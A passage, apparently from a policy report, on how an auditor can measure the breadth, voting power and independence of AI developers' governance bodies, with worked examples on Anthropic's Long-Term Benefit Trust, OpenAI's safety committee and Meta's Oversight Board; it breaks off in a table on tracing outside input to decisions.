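The effective number is also better than the raw index for making comparisons. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that a community with sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, so a measure of diversity should double. The effective number doubles, but the Blau index rises only from 0.875 to 0.938 because it flattens out near the top of its range. Jost shows how this can mislead, using butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other, yet a standard comparison of raw indices made the two layers look 95% similar. Effective numbers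 gave 59%, on a scale where 50% means no overlap. An auditor should therefore use effective numbers to compare two developers, or one developer in two different years.

### Why 2.79 misleads

By effective numbers, the board with five insiders is almost as broad as the board with three equal groups, because its extra categories nearly make up for its poor balance. But five is a majority of nine, so the insiders win every vote if they vote together, and you can't see this from the score. You can see it by applying ANSI's cap, which limits each category to a third of the seats. Only the 3-3-3 board meets that cap, and the board with five insiders fails even the looser test, which forbids a majority.

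The Banzhaf index measures each voter's share of the power to decide a vote. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965, according to LibreTexts' *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index*. The calculation covers every combination of voters that has enough votes to win. A voter is critical to a combination if it would lose without them. Each voter's index is the number of times they are critical, divided by the total for all voters. A voter here can be a person or a bloc that always votes together.

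Suppose each category on the 3-3-3 board votes as a bloc and a decision needs five votes. Any two blocs can win with six votes, and all three can win with nine. In each of the three pairs, both blocs are critical. When all three agree, no bloc is critical, because the other two would win without it. That makes six critical appearances, two for each bloc, so each has one third of the voting power.

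On the board with five insiders, the insider bloc wins alone. It is critical in every winning combination because the four outsiders have only four votes between them. The outsiders cannot change a decision even by voting together, so none of them is ever critical and each has a voting power of zero.

If the rules require six votes, the insiders need at least one outsider. The four outsiders can form 15 groups of one or more, so there are 15 winning combinations, and the insiders are critical in all of them. An outsider is critical only when no other outsider joins, which happens once for each of the four, bringing the total to 19 critical appearances. The insiders have 15/19 of the voting power, about 79%, and each outsider has 1/19, about 5%. At seven votes, the same method gives the insiders 11/23 and each outsider 3/23, so the outsiders together have slightly more than half. The membership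 and its Blau index are the same throughout.

Two boards can also have the same score but divide power very differently. On a board with blocs of four, three and two, the squared shares add up to 29/81, the same as on the board with five insiders. But here no bloc has a majority, and any two together have at least the five votes needed to win, so each has a third of the power.

| Seats by category | Blau index | Effective categories | Voting power if five votes decide | Voting power if six votes decide |
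|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.667 | 3.00 | One third each | One third each |
| 7, 1, 1 | 0.370 | 1.59 | All with the bloc of seven | All with the bloc of seven |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.642 | 2.79 | All with the insiders | Insiders 15/19; each outsider 1/19 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.642 | 2.79 | One third each | 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 |

Real institutions have given members votes that could never matter. In 1964 the six supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, in proportion to the voters in their districts, and a measure needed 58 votes to pass. Lecture slides from the University of Kansas show that any two of the three largest districts could pass a measure together, which left the other three with no power, including North Hempstead with 18% of the votes. Banzhaf used his index to argue that this system was unfair. Luxembourg also had no power in the European Economic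 Community. The Mathematics Democracy Institute counts 42 cases of a country being critical there, and none of them is Luxembourg's.

Small groups sometimes have more voting power than their size suggests. Moravian University's *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* gives an example from the Scottish Parliament in which the Liberal Democrats had 14 more seats than the Greens but the same voting power, because each party was needed by the same number of winning coalitions. An auditor therefore has to calculate voting power rather than infer it from seat shares.

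The result depends heavily on the assumption that insiders vote as a bloc. If all nine members decide independently, each has one ninth of the power. If one insider breaks away and the other four stay together, the four no longer have a majority on their own. They hold 75% of the power, and the other five members have 5% each. The auditor should calculate the figures with and without blocs, then read the minutes to see which better matches how members vote. Employees who report to the same chief executive have an obvious reason to vote alike, so a claim that they vote independently should be supported by recorded votes in which they split.

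The choice of index matters much less here. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains that the main alternative to the Banzhaf index, the Shapley-Shubik index, depends on the order in which voters join a coalition. When six votes are needed, Shapley-Shubik gives the insiders 80% of the power and each outsider 5%, almost the same as Banzhaf.

Neither index applies to a council whose advice the company can ignore, because holding a third of the votes there gives a group a say only in what the council recommends. The indices also leave out persuasion, including how many outsiders it takes before a majority listens, a question studied in critical-mass research.

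### Who draws the categories

The easiest way to improve a score is to redraw the categories. If the developer counts research, product, legal, security and policy staff as separate categories on the board with five insiders, each member is the only one in their category. The board then has nine effective categories, the maximum for nine seats. If the auditor instead counts the insiders as one category and the four outsiders as another, the same board scores 1.98. Measures of voting power can be distorted in the same way if the auditor takes the blocs from the developer's labels, because five departments with one vote each would look like five independent voters even though they share an employer.

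Stirling gives an example from energy policy. "Renewable energy" can be one category or it can be wind, solar, hydro, tidal and so on, and a count of categories depends on that choice. His remedy is to score how different each pair of categories is, multiply each score by the two categories' shares, and add up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the difference between categories i and j, and the sum covers each pair once. If every difference is 1, D is half the Blau index, so a council with three members each from AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers scores 0.333. If the auditor judges these industries to be closely related and sets each difference at 0.2, D falls to 0.067. A council with three members each from industry, labour and civil society would still score 0.333 if its differences stayed at 1.

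The 0.2 is a judgement, as Stirling accepts, and someone else might say 0.5. He doubts that any single index can combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, and offers the formula as a way to test how much the answer depends on people's assumptions. An audit should therefore have at least two parties, such as the developer and a consumer group, score the differences. If the board looks broad under both sets of scores, the dispute over categories hardly matters. If it looks broad only under the developer's scores, the auditor should publish the disagreement between the two sets.

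The developer should not define the categories alone, for the same reason that it should not grade its own safety tests. Leaving them entirely to the auditor is also risky, because the auditor's clients and opinions could bias its choices. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to publish draft categories, invite comments from the groups on the list, and settle the final version before anyone sees a score.

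### Members who fit several categories

Many people whom developers want as members have more than one affiliation. Suppose a board has three members each from industry, academia and civil society, but two of the academics earn most of their income as consultants to AI companies. By job title, the board has three effective categories. By income, it has five members from industry, one from academia and three from civil society, which gives industry a majority and reduces the number of effective categories to 2.31.

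The auditor could instead count each consultant as half industry and half academia, which gives shares of 4, 2 and 3 and an effective number of 2.79. Fractions work for the Blau index but not for voting power, because each member casts a whole vote. To measure voting power, the auditor has to assign each consultant wholly to one bloc or the other and try both. Where the classification decides whether one interest has a majority, that fact matters more than any of the scores. The auditor can also use it to decide which members' finances to examine first, since testing independence takes much longer than counting members.

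### Empty categories and small bodies

A group with no seats has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. A board with three members each from the developer's staff, its investors and its business customers therefore scores 0.667, the same as a board with equal numbers of staff, users and workers. This is the index's most serious weakness for this purpose, because the people missing from a board are often the ones least able to complain about it.

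Harrison and Klein mention dividing the Blau index by its maximum, which helps somewhat. If the auditor recognises only the three categories present, the board of staff, investors and customers gets a perfect 1. With the eight groups from the chatbot example, the maximum is 0.875 and the adjusted score is 0.76. That still seems high for a board with nobody from five of the eight groups. Readers learn more from a plain statement of coverage, such as "three of eight affected groups have a seat", especially if it also names the other five. Not every group needs a seat, and some may do better with a right to raise matters from outside, but the developer should have to explain each omission.

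Most governance bodies are also so small that one appointment can change the figures a lot. On a committee of four, the size of OpenAI's, members from four different categories give an effective number of 4. Replacing one of them with someone from the same category as one of the other three lowers it to 2.67. The drop is correct, since one seat is a quarter of the committee, but when one appointment matters this much, it makes little sense to rank developers by differences in the second decimal place.

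In a small body, the score also depends noticeably on whether the two people are drawn with or without replacement. Drawing without replacement, so that the two are always different people, raises the 3-3-3 board's score from 0.667 to 0.750 and the score of the board with five insiders from 0.642 to 0.722. Each change is about three times as large as the original gap between the boards, so an auditor who compares scores from two sources should check that they used the same version. Publishing the seat counts alongside the index solves most of these problems, because anyone can then recalculate the scores.

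### Belonging to a group and speaking for it

The index counts one member from labour whether that person is a union's nominee or a former warehouse worker the company picked, although only the nominee represents other workers.

An auditor can count the members from each category in two ways. The first count includes everyone who belongs to the category by occupation, experience or circumstances. The second includes only members whom an organisation from that category chose and can recall. A board might have three labour members on the first count and one on the second, in which case the developer could fairly claim to include workers' experience but only one workers' representative. For some groups, such as people harmed by a product they never used, the second count may always be zero because no organisation exists to choose anyone. The auditor should say so, since the developer can't be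 blamed for that as it could be for ignoring an established union.

Diversity is a property of a group, so an auditor can verify how an appointment changes the membership, and in which respect, but not whether an appointee is "diverse". Stirling complains that people often blur this distinction in policy debates.

### Does a broader group decide better?

The case for breadth often rests on the claim that diverse groups make better decisions. This is plausible because members with different training and contacts bring different information. Harrison and Klein note that the first person from a new category adds the most, so by this argument even one outsider on a board of insiders is worth having, whatever their voting power. But other theories predict the opposite, because people tend to trust and cooperate with those who resemble them, and a group with sharply opposed opinions may split into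 camps.

In 2007, Harrison and Klein called the accumulated findings on differences within groups "weak, inconsistent, or both". Webber and Donahue had pooled earlier studies in a 2001 meta-analysis and found no dependable effect on performance or cohesion, either from task-related differences, such as length of service, or from others, such as ethnicity. A 2003 narrative review found few patterns. A lack of research doesn't explain these results, since Harrison and Klein's search found 134 studies of diversity from 2003 alone, up from 19 in 1988.

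Harrison and Klein blame part of the confusion on measurement, because researchers often set out to study variety or separation but used an index of inequality. If one member of an eight-person team is old and the rest are young, the coefficient of variation is near its maximum, although the team contains only two age groups. Mixed results from mismatched measures don't show that diversity helps or that it has no effect.

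The findings on disparity, meaning inequality, are more suggestive. Harrison and Klein cite a 1988 study of top management teams by Eisenhardt and Bourgeois. When the chief executive had far more power than the other executives, the chief executive tended to control and withhold information, the others formed alliances, and the team performed worse. The same could easily happen on a safety committee if only its chair sees the test results.

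None of this research tested AI safety committees, and a released model that causes no visible harm doesn't prove that the committee chose well. The general evidence therefore can't support a developer's claim that its diverse council makes its models safer. The claim that the council brings in knowledge and interests the company lacks is easier to defend, because an auditor can check it. The argument from fairness doesn't depend on the performance studies.

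### Demographic traits, expertise and interests

Boards usually report diversity by sex, ethnicity or nationality, partly because these are easier to count than interests. Such figures can be accurate but irrelevant to a claim about stakeholder diversity. For example, a board of five men and four women who all work for AI companies has a Blau index of 0.494 for sex, almost the maximum of 0.5, but an index of zero for interest categories.

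There are still reasonable arguments for counting demographic traits. If a speech system fails more often for people with certain accents, someone with one of those accents may notice the problem before testing reveals it. A body that excludes most of the population may also struggle to earn public trust, a concern reflected in the American rule on research ethics boards. The argument against counting them is that a trait is a poor guide to what someone knows or wants. A count by sex, for example, would not distinguish a woman who runs a cloud business from one who lost her job to a chatbot.

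Harrison and Klein suggest that the same trait can work as separation, variety or disparity, depending on the group's task and on what its members believe about the trait. Age may divide a committee that sets retirement benefits by self-interest. Among software engineers repairing an old system, it may indicate who knows the older programming methods, and in an orchestra it may bring status. So a developer that counts age or ethnicity towards the breadth of its safety committee should explain how the trait relates to the committee's work. If the developer can't, an auditor should not accept the number as evidence of breadth.

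The auditor should also count expertise separately. A machine-learning researcher, a virologist and a lawyer cover three fields, but they belong to a single interest category if all three live on grants from the developer. The auditor should report interests, expertise and demographic traits as three separate results. Averaging them would give a number with no clear meaning, because the maximum Blau index depends on the number of categories. The auditor should use the result for interests to judge a claim about external stakeholders.

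American law has also made demographic disclosure harder to require. In August 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved rules for companies listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Fifth Circuit Vacates Order Approving Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*, companies had to publish a yearly table of their directors' self-identified characteristics. They also had to have at least two diverse directors, including one woman and one person who identified as an underrepresented minority or LGBTQ+, or explain why they didn't, so the rules didn't force any company to change its board.

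A panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rules in October 2023. The full court reheard the case, *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*, and vacated the SEC's approval 9 to 8 on 11 December 2024, as Cahill's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules* (2025) reports. The majority held that the approval violated the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the law on how agencies make decisions. Under the test quoted in Kramer Levin's *Nasdaq's Diversity Disclosure Rules Struck Down by En Banc Fifth Circuit*, an exchange's rule needs "some connection to an actual, enumerated purpose of the Act". Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024) reports that Nasdaq said it would not seek further review, and interprets the decision as a sign that the court may welcome challenges to similar disclosure rules.

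The ruling concerned what the SEC may approve under one statute, so it doesn't prevent a developer from counting its own members or an auditor from publishing the count. But a US regulator that wanted AI developers to publish a table of interest categories could face the same objection about its authority, even if the table left out race and sex. A legislature could avoid that objection by writing the requirement into law. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their internal governance, and requiring them to list each safety body's members and the category each belongs to would be a modest addition.

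## Who appoints, pays and removes the members

A member's interest category doesn't show whether she can disagree with the developer without risking her pay or her seat. To tell whether she is independent or only nominally so, an auditor has to find out who pays her and who can remove her.

### What to ask about each member

Employment is the easiest tie to check, because employees appear on the payroll. Fees are harder to judge because their effect depends on a member's other income. A fee of $100,000 a year makes little difference to a retired executive, but it could be more than half of a charity worker's income.

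Shares can matter far more than fees. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, someone who owned 0.001% of the company would have $15 million in shares, and would lose $1.5 million if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%. An auditor should ask about stock options and shares kept from a previous job, as well as anything the developer pays now.

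A developer can also support a member's institution without paying the member, for example by funding her laboratory, donating to her think tank or giving her university free computing time. Her tax return won't show this support, so the auditor needs the institution's accounts or donor list. Past ties also matter, such as a job with the developer or a company founded with its chief executive. Future ties matter because a trustee who hopes for an executive post like the one Cuéllar took has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that incentive.

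The remaining questions are about control, starting with who nominates the members and whether the chief executive can block a name. Another is how long a term lasts and who decides on renewal, since a one-year term gives that person or group a yearly chance to drop a critic. It also matters whether someone can remove a member at will or only for cause, meaning a listed reason such as misconduct. The last question is who controls the body's budget. If management does, the members have to ask management for money to hire an expert to check its claims.

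A member's independence depends on the combination of who appoints, pays and removes them. Judges are paid entirely by the state and still rule against it, because the government can't easily cut their pay or dismiss them for a ruling. An outside member who receives a large fee but has the same protections may be more independent than an unpaid member who lacks them.

### Stock-exchange tests of independence

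Stock exchanges have the most widely used definitions of an independent director. Nasdaq generally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent. The board judges who qualifies, but the rules exclude anyone the company has employed in the past three years, or paid more than $120,000, on top of board fees, in any twelve months of that period. They also exclude any executive, partner or controlling shareholder of an organisation if its payments to or from the company exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. Similar limits apply to directors' close relatives. The New York Stock Exchange has comparable rules with different thresholds.

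These tests catch the obvious cases, and an auditor can apply them to any safety governance body. But they leave large gaps. A professor isn't an executive of her university, so a $2 million grant from the developer to her laboratory doesn't count. Even if she ran a university with $4 billion in revenue, the developer could pay it up to $200 million a year for services before she failed the test.

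The 5% threshold also works badly for small firms that depend on a large supplier. Suppose an entrepreneur's only product runs on the developer's models. She pays the developer, so the rule compares her payments with the developer's revenue. If that revenue is $20 billion, she can pay the developer up to $1 billion a year and still pass the test. Yet the developer could ruin her business by cutting off her access.

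Nasdaq doesn't treat share ownership by itself as a bar to independence. That rule suits a test meant to protect shareholders from managers, since a director with shares wants what other shareholders want, but it suits a safety body much less, because the shareholders' wish for an early release may be the problem. A venture capitalist with a large stake can pass Nasdaq's test and still have more to lose from a delay than most employees.

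Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. It exempts such companies from the rules requiring a mostly independent board and an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is a controlled company because its trust elects most of its directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. A trust meant as an outside check has therefore made it easier for an executive to help choose directors. An auditor should ask whether that committee also suggests candidates for the trust's seats.

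### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

A director can pass every financial test and still owe the seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this with a simple ratio:

Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

The reasoning is that chief executives usually influence who joins the board, so directors who arrive later may feel some loyalty to them.

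Suppose a company's chief executive took office in 2020 and doesn't sit on its board. The eight directors joined in 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Five of the eight joined after she took office, so co-option is 62.5%. A second version of the measure weights directors by length of service, on the assumption that newcomers have less influence. In 2026 the eight have served a total of 49 years, and the five later arrivals have served 19 of those, so co-option is 39%.

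If the director from 2014 is an employee and the other seven pass the exchange's independence tests, the company can report that 88% of its board is independent. But only two of the eight directors (25%) are independent and also joined the board before the chief executive took office.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied large American companies and found that as co-option rose, boards became less likely to replace the chief executive for poor performance. Investment and chief executives' pay also rose, but the link between pay and performance did not strengthen to match. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office explained these differences better than the total share who were independent. The study covered pay, dismissals and investment, so it can't show that co-opted directors approve unsafe products. Still, a director who hesitates to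 dismiss a failing chief executive may well hesitate to stop a release that the chief executive wants.

The ratio needs adapting for a company whose founder still runs it. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began in 2021, so every later director counts as co-opted, including those the trust elected. An auditor of such a company should instead count the members whose appointment needed an executive's agreement.

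### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as independent and "financially disinterested", with no financial stake in the company. The trust has five seats, and existing trustees choose new ones. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that terms last one year and that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Trustees who work with the chief executive may hesitate to appoint someone he dislikes, even though consultation doesn't give him a veto.

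The trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three through Founder LLC, a company they own together. Its single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, so if a simple majority decides, any four of the seven founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke.

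The trust elects four of the seven directors, so it loses its majority if one of its seats is empty, as happened in 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) listed three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and a trust seat that had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he and the two other shareholder-elected directors could have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors. In July, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, wrote in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that trust-appointed directors held a majority. By loops' account, the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but its directors held only three of the six that were filled.

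The trust cannot directly stop a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive either. To do either, it would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions.

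The trust's independence also depends on who can change it. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues described this provision in 2023 as a failsafe for stockholders. The structure that Anthropic adopted for its listing shifts the power to override the trust toward management. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of voting stock for limited purposes, and Rijo reports that they lose it if they join a competitor. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree. That requirement protects the trust from sudden change, but gives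 it less protection from founders who have their employees' support.

Yoshino and Lemos also complained in July that the trust's governing agreement was secret, which was true at the time. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later, and Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits. The criticism no longer holds, and an auditor should now use the filed agreement instead of older summaries. Checking the text for omissions is worthwhile because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts in the same filing.

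The published rules don't show how the trustees use them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust, which helps, but an auditor would also want to know which candidates the trustees considered, what the company told them about each one, and what advice they gave on AI risks.

Anthropic's trustees are therefore independent of its investors, but only partly independent of its management. Yoshino and Lemos object to the trustees' one-year terms, but these are less worrying because the chief executive doesn't decide on renewals. The company's influence over appointments and the insiders' power to overrule the trust seem to be larger weaknesses.

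### OpenAI's safety committee and foundation

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power over releases. As Stokel-Walker reports, it can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when the company restructured, so OpenAI can't withdraw it just by editing a company policy. But the committee has to choose to step in. Normally, an internal group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

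The memorandum also confirms the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, which makes this power a weaker check than it would be if different people ran the two organisations. These directors are responsible for both the company's success and restraining it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

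Two committee members are exceptions. Zico Kolter, the chair, serves only on the foundation's board, though the memorandum lets him attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. Paul Christiano is a foundation director and a non-voting observer on the company's board. This arrangement is sensible because both can follow what the company is doing without being responsible for its profits.

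Separate seats don't solve the problem of the foundation's finances. The foundation owns 26% of the company, so halting a release could reduce the money it has for charitable work, even if Kolter and Christiano, who serve the foundation, lost nothing themselves.

The foundation's directors choose their own successors. In October 2025 they included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so he could vote on who would oversee him. In September 2024 OpenAI named four committee members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Only D'Angelo was on the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019, so co-option was also high here, at 75%. Adding Christiano raises it to 80% if the other four are still on the committee.

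OpenAI's history shows why an auditor should look beyond formal powers of removal. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, as it was entitled to do. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that directors can lose their seats because they used their powers, whatever the bylaws provide. It doesn't show what happens when a board blocks a dangerous model, because, as Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety.

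Kolter and Christiano are more separate from OpenAI than their colleagues on the committee, but the committee as a whole is not independent of the company. Still, it can stop a release, which is a stronger power than any that Anthropic's trustees can exercise directly.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it can't take the money back. The trust pays the members and staff, so Meta can't cut a member's fee after an unwelcome ruling. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta will then decide whether to provide more. An auditor should ask how many years of spending the trust can still cover, because members are in a weaker position with six months of funding left than with six years.

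Meta appointed the trustees and chose the board's first co-chairs, who then selected the other early members jointly with the company. Since then the board has chosen new members and the trustees have formally appointed them. Meta and the public can propose candidates. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member ruled on a case.

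Of the three structures, Meta's Oversight Board protects individual members best. Their colleagues decide who stays, and Meta can't remove a member over a ruling or stop a member's pay. The main limit on the board's independence is how much Meta next pays to fund it.

### The members' backgrounds

The table compares independence and breadth. It places each person in one interest category by main occupation, or by best-known post for those who have moved on. The Anthropic figures are from October 2026. The OpenAI figures assume that the four committee members from September 2024 have stayed and that Christiano has joined them.

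| Interest category | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's board | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives and investors | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other business | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Academia and research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Civil society | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Former officials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty seats | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |

UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* names four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke formerly chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Their expertise is varied, but they represent a much narrower set of interests. All four made their careers at American institutions, and none came from a union, a consumer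 body or a group of people harmed by AI.

Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but it is not the main field of any of these four. Stubbs comes closest, having written about the problem of reproducing research that uses AI models. thezvi describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, which fits these trustees' backgrounds. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, which would make the trustees' expertise matter more.

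The board has a narrower range of backgrounds than the trust, whose own range is limited. The trust's three directors in October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic didn't say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops infers it from the other seats. The remaining directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist elected by preferred shareholders. Liddell has also held senior jobs in business, and if he is counted in that category, the whole board has a business or investment background.

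There is a reasonable case for choosing such people. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has experience with products that need regulatory approval. That experience is relevant to the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of him and Liddell. It doesn't make either of them a representative of patients or workers, and an auditor should also ask whether Novartis buys Anthropic's services. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but this rule doesn't automatically apply to the directors they elect. The director pay terms in Anthropic's filing should show whether those directors receive shares.

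OpenAI's committee has members with backgrounds in computer science, business, law and the military, but nobody from labour, civil society or a users' organisation. D'Angelo is counted under "other business", but he could also count as a customer, because his company, Quora, sells access to OpenAI's models, among others, through its app Poe.

The Oversight Board is much more geographically diverse. Its first twenty members, announced in May 2020, came from every inhabited continent, and five were from the United States. Their occupations were less varied. Most were law professors, human rights advocates, journalists or former officials, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a former editor of The Guardian. No seat belonged to the workers who moderate Meta's content, and no users' organisation chose a member. The board is therefore fairly independent and regionally diverse, but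 it represents only a moderate range of interests. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee are partly independent and have little diversity of region or interests.

### What Oversight Board members want AI companies to copy

Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies set up independent bodies to rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Under their proposal, each body would have irrevocable funding and control its own membership. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. The body would have a defined remit and a duty to act. Some of its decisions would bind the company, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest.

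Anthropic's trust meets some of these conditions. Trustees choose their successors, although they must consult the company first, and the company can't ignore the directors they elect. But the trust doesn't rule on releases or publish reasoned decisions, and trustees serve short terms. OpenAI's committee has binding power, at least over releases, but it doesn't choose its own members, because the foundation's whole board appoints them. Neither body has a worldwide membership.

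Yoshino and Lemos also want a standard that the company can't change when it becomes inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as its standard. For an AI company, they would accept a charter or a "constitution" like the one Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, if the company has committed to it in advance. Their colleague Suzanne Nossel has criticised that constitution for having no enforcement mechanism and for not recognising the rights of Claude's users. An outside body with binding powers could enforce the constitution, but someone would still have to add users' rights to it.

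The proposal fits some AI decisions better than others. If a panel overrules Meta about a post, Meta can restore the post, but a developer can't reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it. A panel for AI would therefore have to rule before release, and often quickly. It would also need access to confidential test results and members who understand them. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions differ, but they think the problem of restraining a powerful private company is the same. Their comparison seems right about money, terms and removal, but it is less convincing about expertise, since regional diversity doesn't help a panel judge whether a safety test was sound.

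They also have an interest in the model they recommend. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which their article discloses, and their conditions largely describe how that board works. If the board came to guide AI companies, as some members have suggested, it would gain new work and perhaps new funders. This doesn't make their advice wrong, and they know things from serving on such a body that outsiders don't. But their interest may help explain why their conditions include diverse regions and cultures but not seats for labour or users, which the Oversight Board also lacks.

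## Tracing outside input to decisions

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee have no members from unions or users' organisations, so these groups can influence either body only from outside. Developers invite outside input through consultations, panels, complaint routes and contracts with experts. To find out whether this input affects decisions, an auditor needs to trace it through records the developer kept at the time.

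### The channels and their records

In a consultation, a developer publishes a draft, such as a new safety framework or rules for how its models behave, and invites comments. It should keep the draft, the dates, every comment and a final text that shows what changed. It should also record who each commenter works for or represents, because 500 comments from business customers cover only one interest category.

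A deliberative panel is a small group, often picked by lottery to resemble the public, that studies and discusses a question before making recommendations. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) found few public examples of such panels in the AI industry. One was a citizens' jury on algorithmic decisions, which DeepMind ran with the Royal Society of Arts. The records to keep are the invitation list, the briefing papers, the names of the speakers and the panel's recommendations in its own words. The briefing papers deserve a close look, since a panel that hears only from the developer's engineers may well agree with them.

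A standing complaint or petition route lets outsiders choose the subject, whereas in a consultation the developer chooses it. The developer should record how many complaints came in, from whom, how many got a decision and what each decision changed. According to the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) of Meta's Oversight Board, the board received 558,235 cases that year and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 cases. One decision can settle a policy that affects millions of posts, so the low share isn't necessarily a failure, but an auditor should ask how the board chose its cases. The route also reaches some people better than others. The United States and Canada accounted for 33% of cases, and sub-Saharan Africa for 3%.

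The last record, which shows whether a decision was carried out, is often the hardest to get. Appeals Centre Europe reviews disputes between users and social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and its decisions don't bind the platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that the Centre is still pushing platforms to tell it consistently whether they have carried out its decisions. A complaints body can therefore keep excellent records of its own decisions without knowing whether anyone acted on them.

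Commissioned experts can see things the public can't, such as an unreleased model, but the developer picks them and sets their questions. The developer should keep a record of the contract, the fee, the expert's full report and its own response. If the report is confidential, an auditor can read it and check whether any published summary is fair. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have, thanks "external reviewers" without naming them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the experts came from law, psychology and philosophy, among other fields. Outsiders can't tell from either statement what any reviewer advised or whether Anthropic took the advice.

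### The decision trail, step by step

The same seven steps apply to every channel, although a complaint route starts with a complaint and not with a draft.

| Step | Record | Gap that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Dated announcement with the draft and a deadline | The developer had already made the decision |
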